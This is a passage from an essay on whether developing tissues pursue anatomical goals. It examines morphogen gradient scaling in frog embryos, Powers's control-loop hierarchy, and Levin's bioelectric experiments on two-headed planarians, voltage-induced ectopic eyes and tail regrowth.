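The first premise, that the end stays the same, is true only within limits. Nagel's definition of persistence also allows for limits, so this alone is no objection. But a defender needs some way to predict which errors a tissue will correct. Otherwise the claim is only that tissues correct whatever they correct. The ivermectin result shows that researchers cannot yet make such predictions reliably.

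It also matters which feature is supposed to stay the same. Driesch's larvae kept their proportions but became smaller, while Fankhauser's newts kept their size but had a different number of cells. It is easy to pick, after the fact, whichever feature stayed constant and call it the goal.

The second premise is that the means vary, and whether they do depends on how one describes them. A baker who puts half the dough in the same oven gets a smaller loaf of much the same shape, but we wouldn't say the dough became bread by different means. Similarly, the cells in Driesch's embryos may have followed their ordinary rules in a smaller group. Even the closing of the half-ball into a sphere, which looks like a new step, may result from a general tendency of cells at an open edge to draw together. The newt tubules are a better example of varied means, because a cell that bends round on itself is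 doing something different from a cell in a ring. The 2012 tadpoles are better still, because their organs moved along different paths.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a marble in a bowl also reaches the same end point by many routes. Supporting the conclusion requires evidence of error correction inside the tissue, and for most of these experiments nobody has identified the sensor.

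Biologists have, however, worked out much of the mechanism for the frog embryo cut in half. It consists of local chemical rules, which leads to the main objection to talk of anatomical goals. If each cell only has to respond to the chemicals around it, the embryo seems to need no goal.

### How a chemical gradient can adjust to an embryo's size

Many embryos use gradients to tell cells where they are. Some cells at one end release a signalling molecule, which spreads and breaks down as it goes, so its concentration falls with distance. In a simple case, the concentration at distance x from the source is

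c(x) = c₀ e^(−x/λ)

where c₀ is the concentration at the source and λ is the distance over which it falls to about 37 percent. If D is how fast the molecule spreads and k is how fast it breaks down, then λ = √(D/k). Suppose that cells form one tissue where the concentration is above some threshold T, and another tissue where it is below. The boundary between the tissues will be at

x = λ ln(c₀/T)

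This formula does not include the embryo's length, which is a problem when an embryo is cut in half. If c₀ = 100, T = 20 and λ = 250 micrometres, the boundary is about 400 micrometres from the source. The first tissue then takes up 40 percent of an embryo 1,000 micrometres long but 80 percent of one 500 micrometres long, which leaves the smaller animal badly out of proportion.

One more molecule can solve the problem. Call it the expander. It slows the breakdown of the signal, so it makes λ longer. It spreads easily through the whole embryo and lasts a long time, and cells make it only where the signal is below a low level E. At first, the signal does not reach the far end in any strength, so the cells there make expander. The expander accumulates and the signal reaches further. When the concentration at the far end rises to E, production stops. If L is the length of the embryo, this happens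 when

c₀ e^(−L/λ) = E, or λ = L / ln(c₀/E)

So λ is now proportional to the length of the embryo. Putting this value into the formula for the boundary gives its position as a fraction of the whole:

x/L = ln(c₀/T) / ln(c₀/E)

The boundary's relative position does not depend on the embryo's length, so with E at about 1.8 it falls at 40 percent in both the long embryo and the short one. The short embryo stops making expander earlier. No cell has measured the embryo or has information about where the boundary should be. This idealised calculation assumes that c₀ stays fixed and that the expander never breaks down, but the result holds approximately if the expander breaks down slowly.

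Frogs appear to have a circuit of this kind. A protein called BMP, present across much of the embryo, causes cells to become belly tissue. The organizer, on the back, releases Chordin, which binds to BMP and blocks it, so back and nerve tissue form where Chordin is plentiful. Certain enzymes cut up Chordin, and another protein, Sizzled, inhibits them. Cells make Sizzled on the belly side, where BMP signalling is strong. In the simple model, Chordin is the signal and Sizzled is the expander.

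Inomata, Shibata and colleagues (2013) studied this circuit in *Scaling of Dorsal-Ventral Patterning by Embryo Size-Dependent Degradation of Spemann's Organizer Signals*. Removing the belly half of an embryo leaves a full-strength source of Chordin in half the space, which would turn too much of the embryo into back tissue if nothing else changed. But the cut also removes the cells that would have made most of the Sizzled. With less Sizzled, the enzymes break down Chordin faster and it spreads less far. BMP signalling then recovers at the new far edge, and the cells there make Sizzled until the two are in balance. Inomata and colleagues found that the half-embryos need Sizzled to develop with normal proportions.

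Ben-Zvi, Shilo and colleagues (2008) had proposed a different circuit in *Scaling of the BMP activation gradient in Xenopus embryos*, in which Chordin carries BMP as well as blocking it. When an enzyme cuts a Chordin molecule, it releases the BMP that molecule was holding. Near the organizer, another Chordin molecule soon binds the BMP again, but the belly side has little Chordin, so BMP stays there and the overall movement is toward the belly. The organizer also makes ADMP, a relative of BMP that travels in the same way. BMP signalling shuts off ADMP production, so the organizer keeps making ADMP until enough signal has built up, which takes more ADMP in a larger embryo. The two proposals differ over which molecule adjusts to size, but in both, production continues until a signal reaches a certain level.

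### Is the circuit a rival to the goal?

The circuit explains how half a frog embryo can make a whole tadpole without any plan of one, but this doesn't show that the embryo has no goal. A thermostat also works by local rules, and explaining how its metal strip bends explains how it pursues its goal.

Levin makes a related distinction between open-loop and closed-loop processes. His example of an open loop is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to the states of their neighbours. Simple rules produce elaborate moving shapes, but nothing in the game responds if someone damages a shape. In a closed loop, the outcome feeds back into the process that produces it. He thinks open loops are a poor model of how bodies grow, partly because there is no practical way to work out which rules would produce a desired shape.

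The frog's circuit is a closed loop. Its variable is the strength of the signal at the far side, and its set-point is the level at which cells stop making Sizzled. The cells' BMP receptors are the sensor, and Sizzled is the effector. The title of Ben-Zvi and Barkai's 2010 paper, *Scaling of morphogen gradients by an expansion-repression integral feedback control*, describes the general scheme in engineering terms. In integral feedback, the correction keeps building up for as long as any error remains.

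The circuit therefore passes the correction test, and because it works across many cells, the goal belongs to the tissue. But the reply supports only a modest goal, a level of signalling at one edge of an embryo, rather than a complete tadpole. Good proportions follow from that level, provided the organizer has its usual strength and the cells respond to the signal in the usual way. If cells began to form belly tissue at the wrong threshold, the boundary would be in the wrong place, and the circuit would not correct it because the signal at the edge would still be correct.

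Some gradients scale without even this much feedback. An embryo could have equal sources of two signals at opposite ends, with each cell becoming front or back tissue according to which signal is stronger. The boundary between the tissues would then be in the middle, whatever the embryo's length. If one source weakened, the boundary would shift and stay shifted, because nothing in the system detects the change. Constant proportions in embryos of different sizes are therefore not enough to show error correction. Showing it requires disturbing the pattern while it is forming and looking for a response.

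The circuit also doesn't explain the older tadpoles, because it sets the proportions of an early embryo, and the displaced jaws moved weeks later, when the organs had already formed. Other local rules may be responsible. If each organ adjusts to its neighbours, as proposed, that would itself be a local rule, and it could amount to either a small goal for each organ or a single goal for the face.

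### An experiment to tell them apart

Fields and Levin describe development as reaching a "target morphology" from many starting points. The process may simply tend to end there, as a self-scaling gradient does, or the tissue may hold a record of the finished anatomy and compare its present shape with it. If there is such a record, it should be possible to change it without changing the machinery that builds the body. That would require knowing where and how the tissue stores the record, as Levin points out for the set-points of homeostatic circuits in general.

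A good test would be to briefly alter the suspected record in a tissue with normal anatomy. Once the drug or other treatment was gone, researchers would check that the anatomy was still normal and then disturb it in different ways, such as removing a part from one animal, moving a part in another and adding cells to a third. If the tissue held a record, all three animals should develop the same new anatomy and return to it after a second injury. A self-scaling process without such a record should go back to making the normal anatomy once the treatment was gone.

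Comparing the results of different injuries shows whether a tissue follows a fixed procedure or works toward a target. A fixed procedure applied to three different injuries should leave three different results, whereas a tissue that compares itself with a target should remove the differences. A lasting change after a brief treatment would not distinguish the two, because some chemical circuits have two stable states, like a light switch, and stay in the second after a single push. Such a circuit has a memory, but the memory may just start a different procedure.

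Tadpoles would allow a simpler test of whether a face has a single goal. Researchers could move an eye and the nearby part of the jaw together, keeping the normal distance between them but putting both in the wrong place on the head. If organs adjust only to their immediate neighbours, the eye and jaw should move little relative to each other, and any correction should begin at the edges of the displaced region. If the tissue compares the whole face with a target, both should move back.

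The ivermectin tadpoles raise a similar question, since the drug may have disabled the correction process or changed its target. If it disabled correction, further damage to the face should remain, but if it changed the target, the tadpoles should repair the damage and return to the same abnormal face. Levin's group reports a result closer to this test in planarian worms, in which a brief electrical treatment changed the body plan that later pieces regrew. Levin also cites salamander tails that slowly turn into limbs after surgeons graft them onto the flank.

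## What it means to deform a part's option space

When a grafted tail turns into a limb, something about its new position must be affecting its cells. Levin thinks the body guides this change without specifying what each cell should do. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he writes that a higher-level system "deforms the option space for the lower-level systems". The lower-level systems can then be less clever and just follow local gradients. He compares this loosely to general relativity, in which matter bends space and objects follow the straightest paths through it.

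Levin's everyday example is a person who wants to stop eating at night. Before bed, the person locks the refrigerator and puts the keys somewhere inconvenient. At midnight the person is hungry and less patient, but too lazy to look for the keys. He describes this as changing the "option space, energy barriers, and reward gradients" of one's future self. These three don't all work in the same way.

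### Four ways to steer a part

There are at least four ways to keep the person from eating at midnight:

1. Dictating steps: a carer stays up all night and decides on every mouthful.
2. Removing options: someone empties the refrigerator.
3. Changing costs or gradients: the keys are in the garden shed, so a snack requires a cold walk.
4. Changing the set-point: a drug reduces the person's appetite, so they stay in bed even though the refrigerator is open.

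Dictating steps is micromanagement, which Levin contrasts with deforming the option space, a phrase broad enough to cover the other three. Deforming the option space resembles the biologist Daniel McShea's idea that larger structures direct smaller ones from outside without controlling their details.

Levin illustrates the trouble with micromanagement by imagining a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. To control the pigeon directly, an experimenter would have to read the visual signals from its neurons, work out which video was playing, and then stimulate other neurons to make the bird walk to a button and press it. A trainer can get the same result by rewarding correct choices, without knowing anything about the bird's brain.

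One way to tell whether an intervention has changed a part's goal or only how hard it is to reach is to offer the part an easy new route to its old set-point. The hungry person will accept a sandwich from a housemate if the keys are in the shed, but will turn it down if the drug has worked.

The distinction also affects what we can infer about the parts from how they are steered. Walls and slopes can steer even a marble, but only a part that has a set-point can have its set-point changed. So evidence that the body resets a tissue's set-point would support both Levin's claim about steering and his claim that the parts have goals, whereas evidence that it bends gradients would support only the claim about steering.

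For a cell, a "cost" may be a physical barrier or current chemical conditions that make a change slow or unlikely. Levin suggests that a tissue might impose costs on its cells through stress signals. A misplaced organ might release signals that its neighbours also react to, so cells in its path could reduce their own stress by moving aside. The tadpole measurements did not test this hypothesis.

### Powers's hierarchy of control loops

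William Powers built a theory of behaviour around changes to set-points. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he analyses control loops like the thermostat's. He calls the set-point the reference value, and the component that compares it with the sensed value the comparator. The sensed value depends on both the loop's output and outside disturbances.

In the simplest case, call the sensed value p, the reference value r, the output o and the disturbance d. If G is how strongly the loop responds to an error, then

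o = G(r − p) and p = o + d

Solving these together gives

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, the dial is at 20 and G is 99. The room settles at 19.8 degrees. Someone opens a window, which would cool the room by 5 degrees if the heating didn't respond. The room cools by only 0.05 degrees. But turning the dial from 20 to 17 lowers the temperature by 2.97 degrees. A good control loop therefore resists almost everything except a change in its reference value.

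This makes it hard to steer a competent part by changing how much effort its options take. If the change pushes the part away from its goal, the part treats it as a disturbance and works against it, just as a determined midnight eater walks to the shed. The change can still alter which route the part takes, or affect something the part doesn't regulate. But the better a part is at reaching its own goal, the more the whole has to rely on changing that goal.

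Powers argued that psychologists had misread engineers' diagrams of control loops. The diagrams show the reference value as an outside input because people set it on machines. In organisms, he said, internal processes set the reference values, and nobody outside can access them directly. He thought "purpose" was another name for such a value.

For a single part, however, the rest of the organism is outside, and in Powers's hierarchy the output of a higher loop is the reference value of a lower one. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) quotes the principle from his 1973 book: "control by means of adjusting reference signals for lower-order systems".

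A ship with a navigator and a helmsman works this way. The navigator compares the ship's position with the intended course and orders a heading. The helmsman compares the compass with that heading and turns the wheel. If a gust swings the bow, the helmsman corrects it, and the navigator does not need to know. If a current carries the ship sideways, the compass still matches the ordered heading, so the helmsman does nothing until the navigator notices the drift and orders a new heading.

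Engineers call this arrangement cascade control. *The cerebellum could solve the motor error problem through error increase prediction* (2014) points out that lower loops shield higher ones from disturbances only if the lower loops work faster. If the helmsman took an hour to correct for a gust, the navigator would see the ship leaving its course and order a new heading to compensate. The ship would then turn too far once the helmsman made his own correction.

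The navigator doesn't need to know how to handle the wheel, or the helmsman the destination, but the navigator has to give the order as a compass heading because that is what the helmsman regulates. So Powers's hierarchy supports only a weaker version of Levin's claim that neither level needs information about the other. The higher level can ignore the lower level's methods, but it has to affect the variable the lower level controls.

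Powers had an idea that would reduce even this requirement. According to *PCT and Beyond* (2016), he proposed that reference values are recordings of past perceptions, which the higher level retrieves by sending an address. The navigator could then ask for "yesterday's heading" without knowing the number.

Some robots use a different design, called subsumption, in which a higher controller takes over from a lower one. *behavior the control of perception*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that suspends its code for walking forward when it senses an obstacle. If the ship worked this way, the navigator would take the wheel and have to deal with the gusts as well as the course.

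Powers's theory is about the behaviour of people and animals, and so is the evidence for his hierarchy. *The Take Control Course*, a paper on a group therapy based on the theory, cites brain imaging and computer models that suggest people organise complex movements hierarchically. But many theories include a hierarchy, and the paper says that only Powers's makes each level's output the reference value for what the next level down should perceive. Marken (2021) explains in *Exploring the Hierarchy* that researchers have to test separately whether control loops are nested this way and which variables each level controls. In his foreword to Powers's collected papers, *Living Control Systems* (1989), Marken wrote that the theory had survived numerous tests but needed many more. Whether the tissues of a body form such a hierarchy is a separate question.

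### A worked example with two resting places

A simple model shows what changing a gradient can do. Imagine a unit that can be anywhere along a line, at a position x, and always moves downhill on a landscape whose height is

V(x) = (x² − 1)² − hx

Height is only an illustration here, although some formal theories of agents use a related quantity called free energy. The higher level can only set h, which tilts the whole landscape to the right. It can't move the unit directly or detect where it is.

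With h = 0, the landscape has two valleys of height 0, at x = −1 and x = 1, and a hill of height 1 between them at x = 0. A unit in the left valley faces a barrier of 1, so it stays where it is. Raising h to 0.5 lowers that barrier to about 0.55.

To find the tilt that removes the barrier altogether, look at the slope of the landscape:

V′(x) = 4x³ − 4x − h

Without any tilt, the climb out of the left valley is steepest at x = −1/√3, where the slope is 8/(3√3), or about 1.54. The tilt subtracts h from the slope everywhere. Once h exceeds about 1.54, no uphill stretch remains on the left, so the left valley disappears and every unit ends up on the right, wherever it started.

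| h | Barrier from the left | Barrier from the right | Bottom of the right valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.55 | x = 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.19 | x = 1.11 |
| 1.54 | 0 | 3 | x = 1.15 |

Suppose that some units can climb a certain height in search of lower ground, like the dog that has to move away from its goal to get around a fence. At h = 0.5, a unit that can climb 0.6 gets across, but one that can climb only 0.3 is stuck. The higher level can get the weaker unit across by raising h to 1, and a unit that cannot climb at all by raising h above 1.54. A better-shaped landscape can therefore make up for a less capable unit. A more capable unit can also make up for a badly shaped landscape, which Levin relies on when he imagines an eye that starts to form in the wrong place and moves into position by itself.

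A more able unit can manage with less tilt, but ability can't replace the tilt entirely. At h = 0 the two valleys are equally deep, so even a unit that can climb over the hill has no reason to prefer the right one. To prefer it, the unit needs either a goal of its own that favours the right or at least a slight tilt, whose direction is set by the sign of h and determines which way the unit goes.

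Random jostling can also carry a unit over the hill. If the jostling has a typical energy of 0.1 on the same scale as V, lowering the hill from 1 to 0.55 makes crossings about eighty times as frequent. These crossings take no skill, so a cell that reaches the right state after V changes might have solved a problem or just been lucky. If it was luck, identical cells would end in different states or take very different amounts of time.

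A single value of h replaces a long list of moves. To dictate one unit's moves from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the higher level would have to specify 20 moves. If each move could go left or right, there would be about a million possible lists. A thousand units in different positions would need a thousand lists, and the higher level would need each unit's position. With h, it has to find only one number, which works for all the units.

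Fields and Levin predict a similar saving for evolution, which could search among a small number of broad interventions instead of all the detailed states of the parts. They suggest measuring the saving with computer models. The example shows how such a saving could arise, but its landscape is smooth and has only one useful direction. If changing h also tilted a dozen other landscapes, finding a good value would be much harder.

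Using the same h for every unit also has drawbacks. The higher level can't send half of the units left and half right unless h varies from place to place, as a chemical gradient does in an embryo. A strong tilt is imprecise, because it leaves units at 1.15 when the target might be 1. The higher level can fix this by returning h to 0 once the units have crossed. They then settle at exactly 1 and stay there, because the hill between the two sides has returned. The brief tilt therefore has a lasting effect, and reversing it would take a tilt of more than 1.54 in the other direction.

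In terms of the four ways of steering, a small h changes costs, and an h above 1.54 removes the option of resting on the left. The unit has no set-point, because it has no sensor or comparator. But an observer who saw only the final positions could easily mistake the right valley's shift from 1 to 1.15 for a change of set-point.

The abilities of the parts can also restrict the choices of the whole. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin says that each level deforms the landscape for the levels above and below it. If units in the model could climb only 0.3, for example, small values of h would be useless to the higher level.

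### A tail that turns into a limb

McMillen and Levin describe an amphibian's tail that slowly became a limb after it was grafted onto the animal's flank, with the cells at its tip turning into toes. Before the change, these cells were at the end of a tail, where they belonged, so nothing in their immediate surroundings was wrong. McMillen and Levin conclude that the cells changed because of an error that exists only at the level of the whole body. They call such cases "powerful but poorly-understood" and don't say how many grafts changed or how completely.

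A change of set-point fits this case best. Tail tissue can restore a tail, since a salamander that loses its tail normally grows another, but the tail grafted onto the flank moved away from that form and toward a different one. In Powers's terms, the body would be giving the graft a new reference value. In a related result that Levin mentions, the cells of a transplanted salamander limb changed how many fingers they made to suit the limb's new position. There, too, the body seems to affect what the tissue builds, and the tissue carries out the details.

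Signals from the flank could produce the same outcome by making it harder for cells to remain tail cells and easier for them to become limb cells, without any record of a limb in the graft. Removing options explains the outcome less well, because the graft remained a tail for some time, so a tail could evidently exist on the flank.

The change might also have spread from neighbour to neighbour, with flank cells altering the cells at the base of the graft, which then altered the cells next to them, and so on to the tip. By the time the change reached the tip, the cells there would have had limb cells as neighbours, so their local surroundings would have been abnormal after all. In that case, the base should change first and the tip last. If the tip began to change while the tissue just behind it was still ordinary tail, McMillen and Levin's explanation would be much stronger.

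To test whether the flank had changed a graft's set-point or only made some outcomes easier to reach than others, researchers could move a partly transformed graft back to the tail stump, out of reach of the flank's signals, and then cut off its end. The graft would regrow toes if it had acquired a new set-point and kept it, but should regrow a tail if its transformation had depended only on the flank's continuing signals.

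The landscape in this case is only an inference from a single outcome. The graft ended up as a limb, so in the model's terms, limb must have been downhill from tail. But that outcome doesn't show how steep the slope was or whether there was ever a barrier.

### Worms that keep regrowing two heads

Researchers know much more about what happens in planarian flatworms. Every cell has a resting potential, a steady voltage across its membrane that ion channels and pumps maintain. Gap junctions, which are channels that join the interiors of neighbouring cells, let one cell's voltage influence the next. A fluorescent dye that responds to voltage reveals a pattern across the whole worm. In a normal worm, the end that should make a head is depolarised, meaning the voltage across its cells' membranes is smaller.

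As Levin recounts in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, researchers altered this pattern by interfering with gap junctions or ion channels, using drugs or RNA interference, which silences genes. Depending on the treatment, the worms regenerated with one head, two heads or none.

When researchers returned the two-headed worms to drug-free water and cut them up again, the pieces regrew two heads through several rounds of cutting. The worms still had their ordinary genome, and a different electrical treatment could return them to one head.

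Other worms had a normal body with one head and one tail, and the genes that are usually active in a head were active only at the front. But the dye showed an altered voltage pattern, with depolarised cells at both ends. When researchers cut out the middle of such a worm, it grew two heads. The altered pattern came before the second head, so it was not a by-product of having two heads. Levin regards it as a stored target that doesn't affect the body until the worm is injured.

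Some worms looked normal after their gap junctions were disturbed, but pieces cut from them regrew one head or two at random. Levin calls these worms cryptic. In the two-valley model, they would be like units near the top of the hill, where a slight push either way determines the outcome.

The treatment is best described by two of the four ways, at different levels. While the drug was present, it changed how cells influenced one another, which altered the costs and gradients for the voltage pattern. The pattern then settled into a new state and stayed there after the drug was gone, as a unit stays in the right valley when h returns to 0. During later regeneration, this state acted as a set-point for the growing tissue. The treatment did not dictate steps, because a drug that interferes with gap junctions contains no instructions for making eyes or a brain. It also did not permanently remove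 the option of having one head, because researchers could restore the one-headed form.

However, the voltage may not be the whole record. Gap junctions also pass small molecules, so interfering with them changes more than the electrical pattern. Results from treatments aimed at ion channels make voltage a more plausible cause, but a change in voltage can have lasting chemical effects that carry the information afterwards.

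The set-point might also be simpler than a plan for a two-headed worm. A piece cut from the middle of a worm has a wound at each end. If the treatment left the tissue with a rule to grow a head at any such wound, every middle piece would grow two heads after each round of cutting, without any target for the body as a whole. Wounds elsewhere could help settle this. A notch in the side of a two-headed worm should produce a third head if the tissue applies the rule to every wound, but should heal without one if the tissue is working toward a body with two heads.

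After researchers temporarily disrupted the gap junctions of planarian worms with unmodified genes, the worms grew heads shaped like those of other planarian species. This result suggests a landscape with several valleys, each corresponding to the head of a different species. Levin uses head shape to illustrate how one level deforms the landscape for another. In his account, the electrical circuit that controls the shape also changes which patterns of gene activity the cells need to build it.

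Lasting changes in anatomy also occur in deer, which shed their antlers and grow new ones every year. Levin reports that a wound at one point on an antler can lead to an extra branch at the same point in later years. Cells in the scalp must keep some trace of where the wound was. A changed set-point could explain this, but so could a lasting local change in the tissue from which the antler grows.

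For the worms, researchers have measured the voltage patterns but not the landscape. Levin says regeneration can be modeled as movement toward the bottom of a valley, and suggests that the overall level of stress might correspond to height. Finding two stable patterns is good evidence for two valleys, but it doesn't show how high the hill between them is. The proportion of worms with two heads doesn't show this either, because a higher hill with a stronger treatment could produce the same proportion.

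Researchers could learn more by giving worms a range of doses, finding the dose at which half of them switch from one head to two, and doing the same for the treatment that switches them back. They could also test doses too weak to cause a switch, after which the voltage pattern should return to normal. In the model, a unit pushed slightly away from the bottom of the left valley returns faster when the valley curves more sharply. That curvature is 8 when h is 0, 4.4 when h is 1, and zero when the valley disappears. So if researchers held worms at a steady dose and gave the voltage pattern a small extra push, it should recover more slowly the closer the dose is to the one that produces a second head. If it recovered equally fast at every dose up to that point, a smooth landscape with two valleys would be the wrong model.

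## Starting an organ with an electrical trigger

In planarian worms, a brief change in voltage can alter how many heads a regenerating piece grows. In frog embryos, it can start an eye in tissue that would otherwise become gut or tail. Pai, Aw and colleagues (2012), in *Transmembrane voltage potential controls embryonic eye patterning in Xenopus laevis*, made such ectopic eyes (eyes that form in an abnormal place) by interfering with a single type of ion channel.

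An ion channel contains no instructions for making a lens or a retina, so the details must come from the tissue. Levin compares the trigger to a subroutine call, but the tissue that responds could be either a subroutine or a subagent.

### How one ion channel changes a cell's voltage

Pumps keep potassium concentrated inside a cell and sodium outside it. Potassium leaks out through its own channels and takes positive charge with it, which leaves the inside of the cell negative. Sodium leaking in has the opposite effect. As *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment* explains, the resting potential depends on how easily each ion crosses the membrane and how much its concentration differs between the two sides.

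If we ignore all other ions, the Goldman equation gives the voltage in millivolts as roughly

V = 25 ln[(K_out + r Na_out) / (K_in + r Na_in)]

where K and Na are the concentrations of potassium and sodium, and r is how easily sodium crosses the membrane compared with potassium. The cells of a frog embryo contain about 90 millimolar potassium and 21 millimolar sodium. Suppose the fluid around them contains 3 and 100, and r is 0.05. The resting potential is then about −61 millivolts. If half the potassium channels stop working, r doubles and the voltage shrinks to about −49, so the cell is depolarised. If the cell doubles its potassium channels instead, r halves and the voltage grows to about −70, so the cell is hyperpolarised.

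The voltage changes that matter in embryos take place over hours, whereas nerve signals last milliseconds. These slower changes can influence development because voltage opens or closes some calcium channels, and calcium affects which genes are active.

### Eyes on the gut and the tail

Pai and colleagues first used a voltage-sensitive dye on normal *Xenopus* embryos. It revealed two small patches in the future head, one on each side, where the cells were hyperpolarised by about 10 millivolts compared with their neighbours. The patches appeared before the two eyes began to form separately. When the researchers labelled the cells in the patches, they found the label later in both the lens and the retina.

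The researchers depolarised these patches to find out whether eyes need them. They injected RNA for one of two unrelated ion channels into the two cells of a four-cell embryo that give rise to the eyes. Nearly half of the tadpoles had malformed or missing eyes, whereas injecting the other two cells had no significant effect. One of the channels depolarises cells by letting chloride out, so adding chloride to the water weakens its effect. With enough chloride, the share of tadpoles with malformed eyes fell from 48 percent to 21 percent.

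To make extra eyes, the researchers injected all four cells with RNA for a faulty part of a potassium channel, which disables the cells' own channels of that type. About 20 percent of the tadpoles had ectopic eye tissue, often only a lens or a patch of the pigmented layer behind the retina, and 7.5 percent had large, complete ectopic eyes. Most of the tissue was in the head, but some was on the gut, along the flank or in the tail. The better-formed eyes had the usual retinal cell types in nearly the usual arrangement. The injections also damaged the normal eyes of about 25 percent of the tadpoles.

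When the researchers added RNA for another potassium channel, one that hyperpolarises cells, ectopic eye tissue appeared in only 2 percent of the tadpoles. This is good evidence that the result depends on voltage rather than on some other effect of the faulty channel. The signal seems to act through calcium. In a separate experiment, 17 of 72 injected embryos grew ectopic eye tissue, but only 2 of 44 did so when a drug blocked their voltage-sensitive calcium channels.

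The voltage apparently has to fall within a narrow range. Pai and colleagues injected embryos with RNA for a sodium channel and kept them in water with 10, 15, 20 or 40 millimolar sodium. Ectopic eyes formed only at 15 millimolar. They suggest that some cells normally have a voltage above the range and others below it, so either a depolarising or a hyperpolarising channel can bring cells into the range. This would also explain why only a few of the injected cells in any tadpole became eye tissue.

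The range in millivolts is uncertain because the researchers predicted the voltages in this experiment from the Goldman equation. An open sodium channel pulls a cell toward a voltage of 25 ln(Na_out/Na_in), which is about −19 millivolts at the lowest concentration and −8, −1 and +16 at the others. Pai and colleagues call the successful condition hyperpolarising, but a pull toward −8 millivolts hyperpolarises only a cell that starts above −8, and would depolarise a cell at −50.

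A narrow range of effective voltages also fits poorly with the tilted landscape in the two-valley model. In that model, once the tilt is strong enough to send every unit to the right, a stronger tilt does the same, whereas in the frog a voltage change can fail by being too large as well as too small.

### Did the injected cells recruit their neighbours?

McMillen and Levin say that if researchers inject only a few cells, those cells can recruit untreated neighbours to help form a lens of normal size. *Bioelectric networks* illustrates this with a lens in which only a few cells carry the blue label that marks injected cells. Recruitment would be important evidence for a subagent, because the tissue would be making up for a shortage of cells.

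The main experiments of 2012 do not establish this. Pai and colleagues injected the label along with the channel to find out whether cells from the normal eye region had migrated to the new sites. They found the label in all the ectopic eye tissue they examined and concluded that the injected cells had become eye tissue where they were. But tissue can contain the label without every cell being labelled, so recruitment remains possible.

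The blue label comes from an enzyme that turns a stain blue. The stain penetrates the centre of a mature lens poorly, so injected cells there can look untreated. A fluorescent label would avoid this problem.

Even if untreated cells join in, this may be an ordinary step of development. In a normal embryo, the future retina signals to the skin above it, and the skin forms the lens. A small patch of injected cells that had started to become retina could turn untreated skin into a lens in the same way, without anything in the tissue detecting that cells were missing.

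McMillen and Levin add that recruitment "does not always work", because the surrounding cells also act to suppress the new eye, and sometimes no eye tissue forms. They do not say how often each outcome occurs.

### Seeing with an eye on the tail

An ectopic eye can also be useful to the animal. Blackiston and Levin (2013) took tissue that was about to form an eye from one frog embryo, grafted it near the tail of another, and removed the recipient's own eyes. These eyes were transplants, so the experiment doesn't show whether an electrically induced eye can see.

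The researchers tested the tadpoles by training them to avoid coloured light. *A Second-Generation Device for Automated Training and Quantitative Behavior Analyses* describes one version of the method. The device lights half of a dish dim red and the other half bright blue, and gives a tadpole a 1.2-milliamp shock while it is in the red half. The pattern turns 90 degrees every ten minutes, so a tadpole can't avoid shocks just by staying still. Since the two halves differ in both colour and brightness, a tadpole could learn to use either.

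Some of the grafted eyes grew nerves to the spinal cord, while others connected to the stomach or grew no nerves. None connected directly to the brain. Of the tadpoles whose grafted eyes had connected to the spinal cord, just over 19 percent learned to avoid the red light.

Tadpoles without any eyes did not learn. This comparison was needed because tadpoles can detect some light without eyes, so a reaction to the light alone would not have shown that the tail eyes worked. *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type* cites the 2013 study as evidence that eyeless tadpoles respond to changes in the colour of light, and suggests that the pineal gland, a light-sensitive organ in the brain, plays a part.

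In a later study, *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, researchers gave tadpoles with grafted eyes a drug that activates certain serotonin receptors and promotes nerve growth from the graft. Among treated tadpoles that learned, the number of shocks fell by half between the first and last training sessions, while it stayed constant among those that did not learn.

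### Tails that regrow after an hour in a drug

Tadpoles can usually regrow a lost tail, with its spinal cord, muscle and blood vessels, in one to two weeks. But *The cellular and molecular mechanisms of tissue repair and regeneration* reports that they briefly lose this ability at stages 46 and 47 of development. Researchers can use this period to look for a trigger that restarts regrowth.

Ion flows are among the early steps of normal regrowth. According to *Endogenous electric fields as guiding cue for cell migration*, cells at the wound pump out protons within 6 hours of a tail's amputation, and more sodium then flows into the regrowing bud. After 24 hours, several signalling pathways that control growth are active, and after 7 days the tail is complete.

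Levin's laboratory started this process artificially at two points. Adams, Masi and Levin (2007) gave tadpoles a proton pump from yeast, and their tails regrew in conditions where they normally would not. The pump is very unlikely to have supplied a plan for a tail, since yeast has none.

Tseng and colleagues (2010) studied the sodium step. *Voltage-gated sodium channels and cancer* recounts that the gene for a sodium channel becomes more active by 18 hours after amputation, and that tadpoles don't regrow their tails if researchers block the channel. Monensin, an ionophore (a drug that carries ions across membranes), restored regrowth by carrying sodium into cells. A one-hour soak in the drug was enough to start regrowth, which takes about a week.

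The proton pump is sufficient to promote tail regrowth in frogs only if much else is in place, although *Spatiotemporal control of cell cycle acceleration during axolotl spinal cord regeneration* describes it as "necessary and sufficient". *The myeloid lineage is required for the emergence of a regeneration-permissive environment* reports that tadpoles regrew less of their tails after researchers killed myeloid cells, a group of immune cells. *Long-Distance Signals Are Required for Morphogenesis of the Regenerating Xenopus Tadpole Tail* presents evidence from laser-damage experiments that the new tail's shape depends on signals from outside the regrowing bud.

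### Older triggers: the organizer and Pax6

Embryologists knew long before these experiments that a small intervention could start a large structure. In 1924, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold reported moving the organizer, the group of cells that patterns the early embryo, from a pale newt embryo to the belly side of a darker one. A second body axis formed there, sometimes with most of the parts of a second embryo. Because the two embryos differed in colour, Spemann and Mangold could tell that much of the new nervous system came from the host. The evidence that untreated tissue is recruited is therefore much stronger for the organizer than for the induced eyes.

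In the 1930s, embryologists discovered that killed organizers and unrelated chemicals, such as the dye methylene blue, could also start nerve tissue in newts. Much of the detail must therefore come from the responding tissue. The results also suggest that a treatment may work simply by disturbing cells that are ready to change. General damage is a less likely explanation in the frog eye experiments, because the hyperpolarising channel largely cancelled the effect of the faulty one.

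The gene Pax6 helps switch on other genes needed to make eyes. In fruit flies, activating it in tissue that would become a leg or wing produces an eye there. Pai and colleagues say that in vertebrates Pax6 alone cannot start an eye outside the tissue that normally forms the front of the nervous system. They contrast this with their voltage treatment, which produced eyes on the gut and in the tail.

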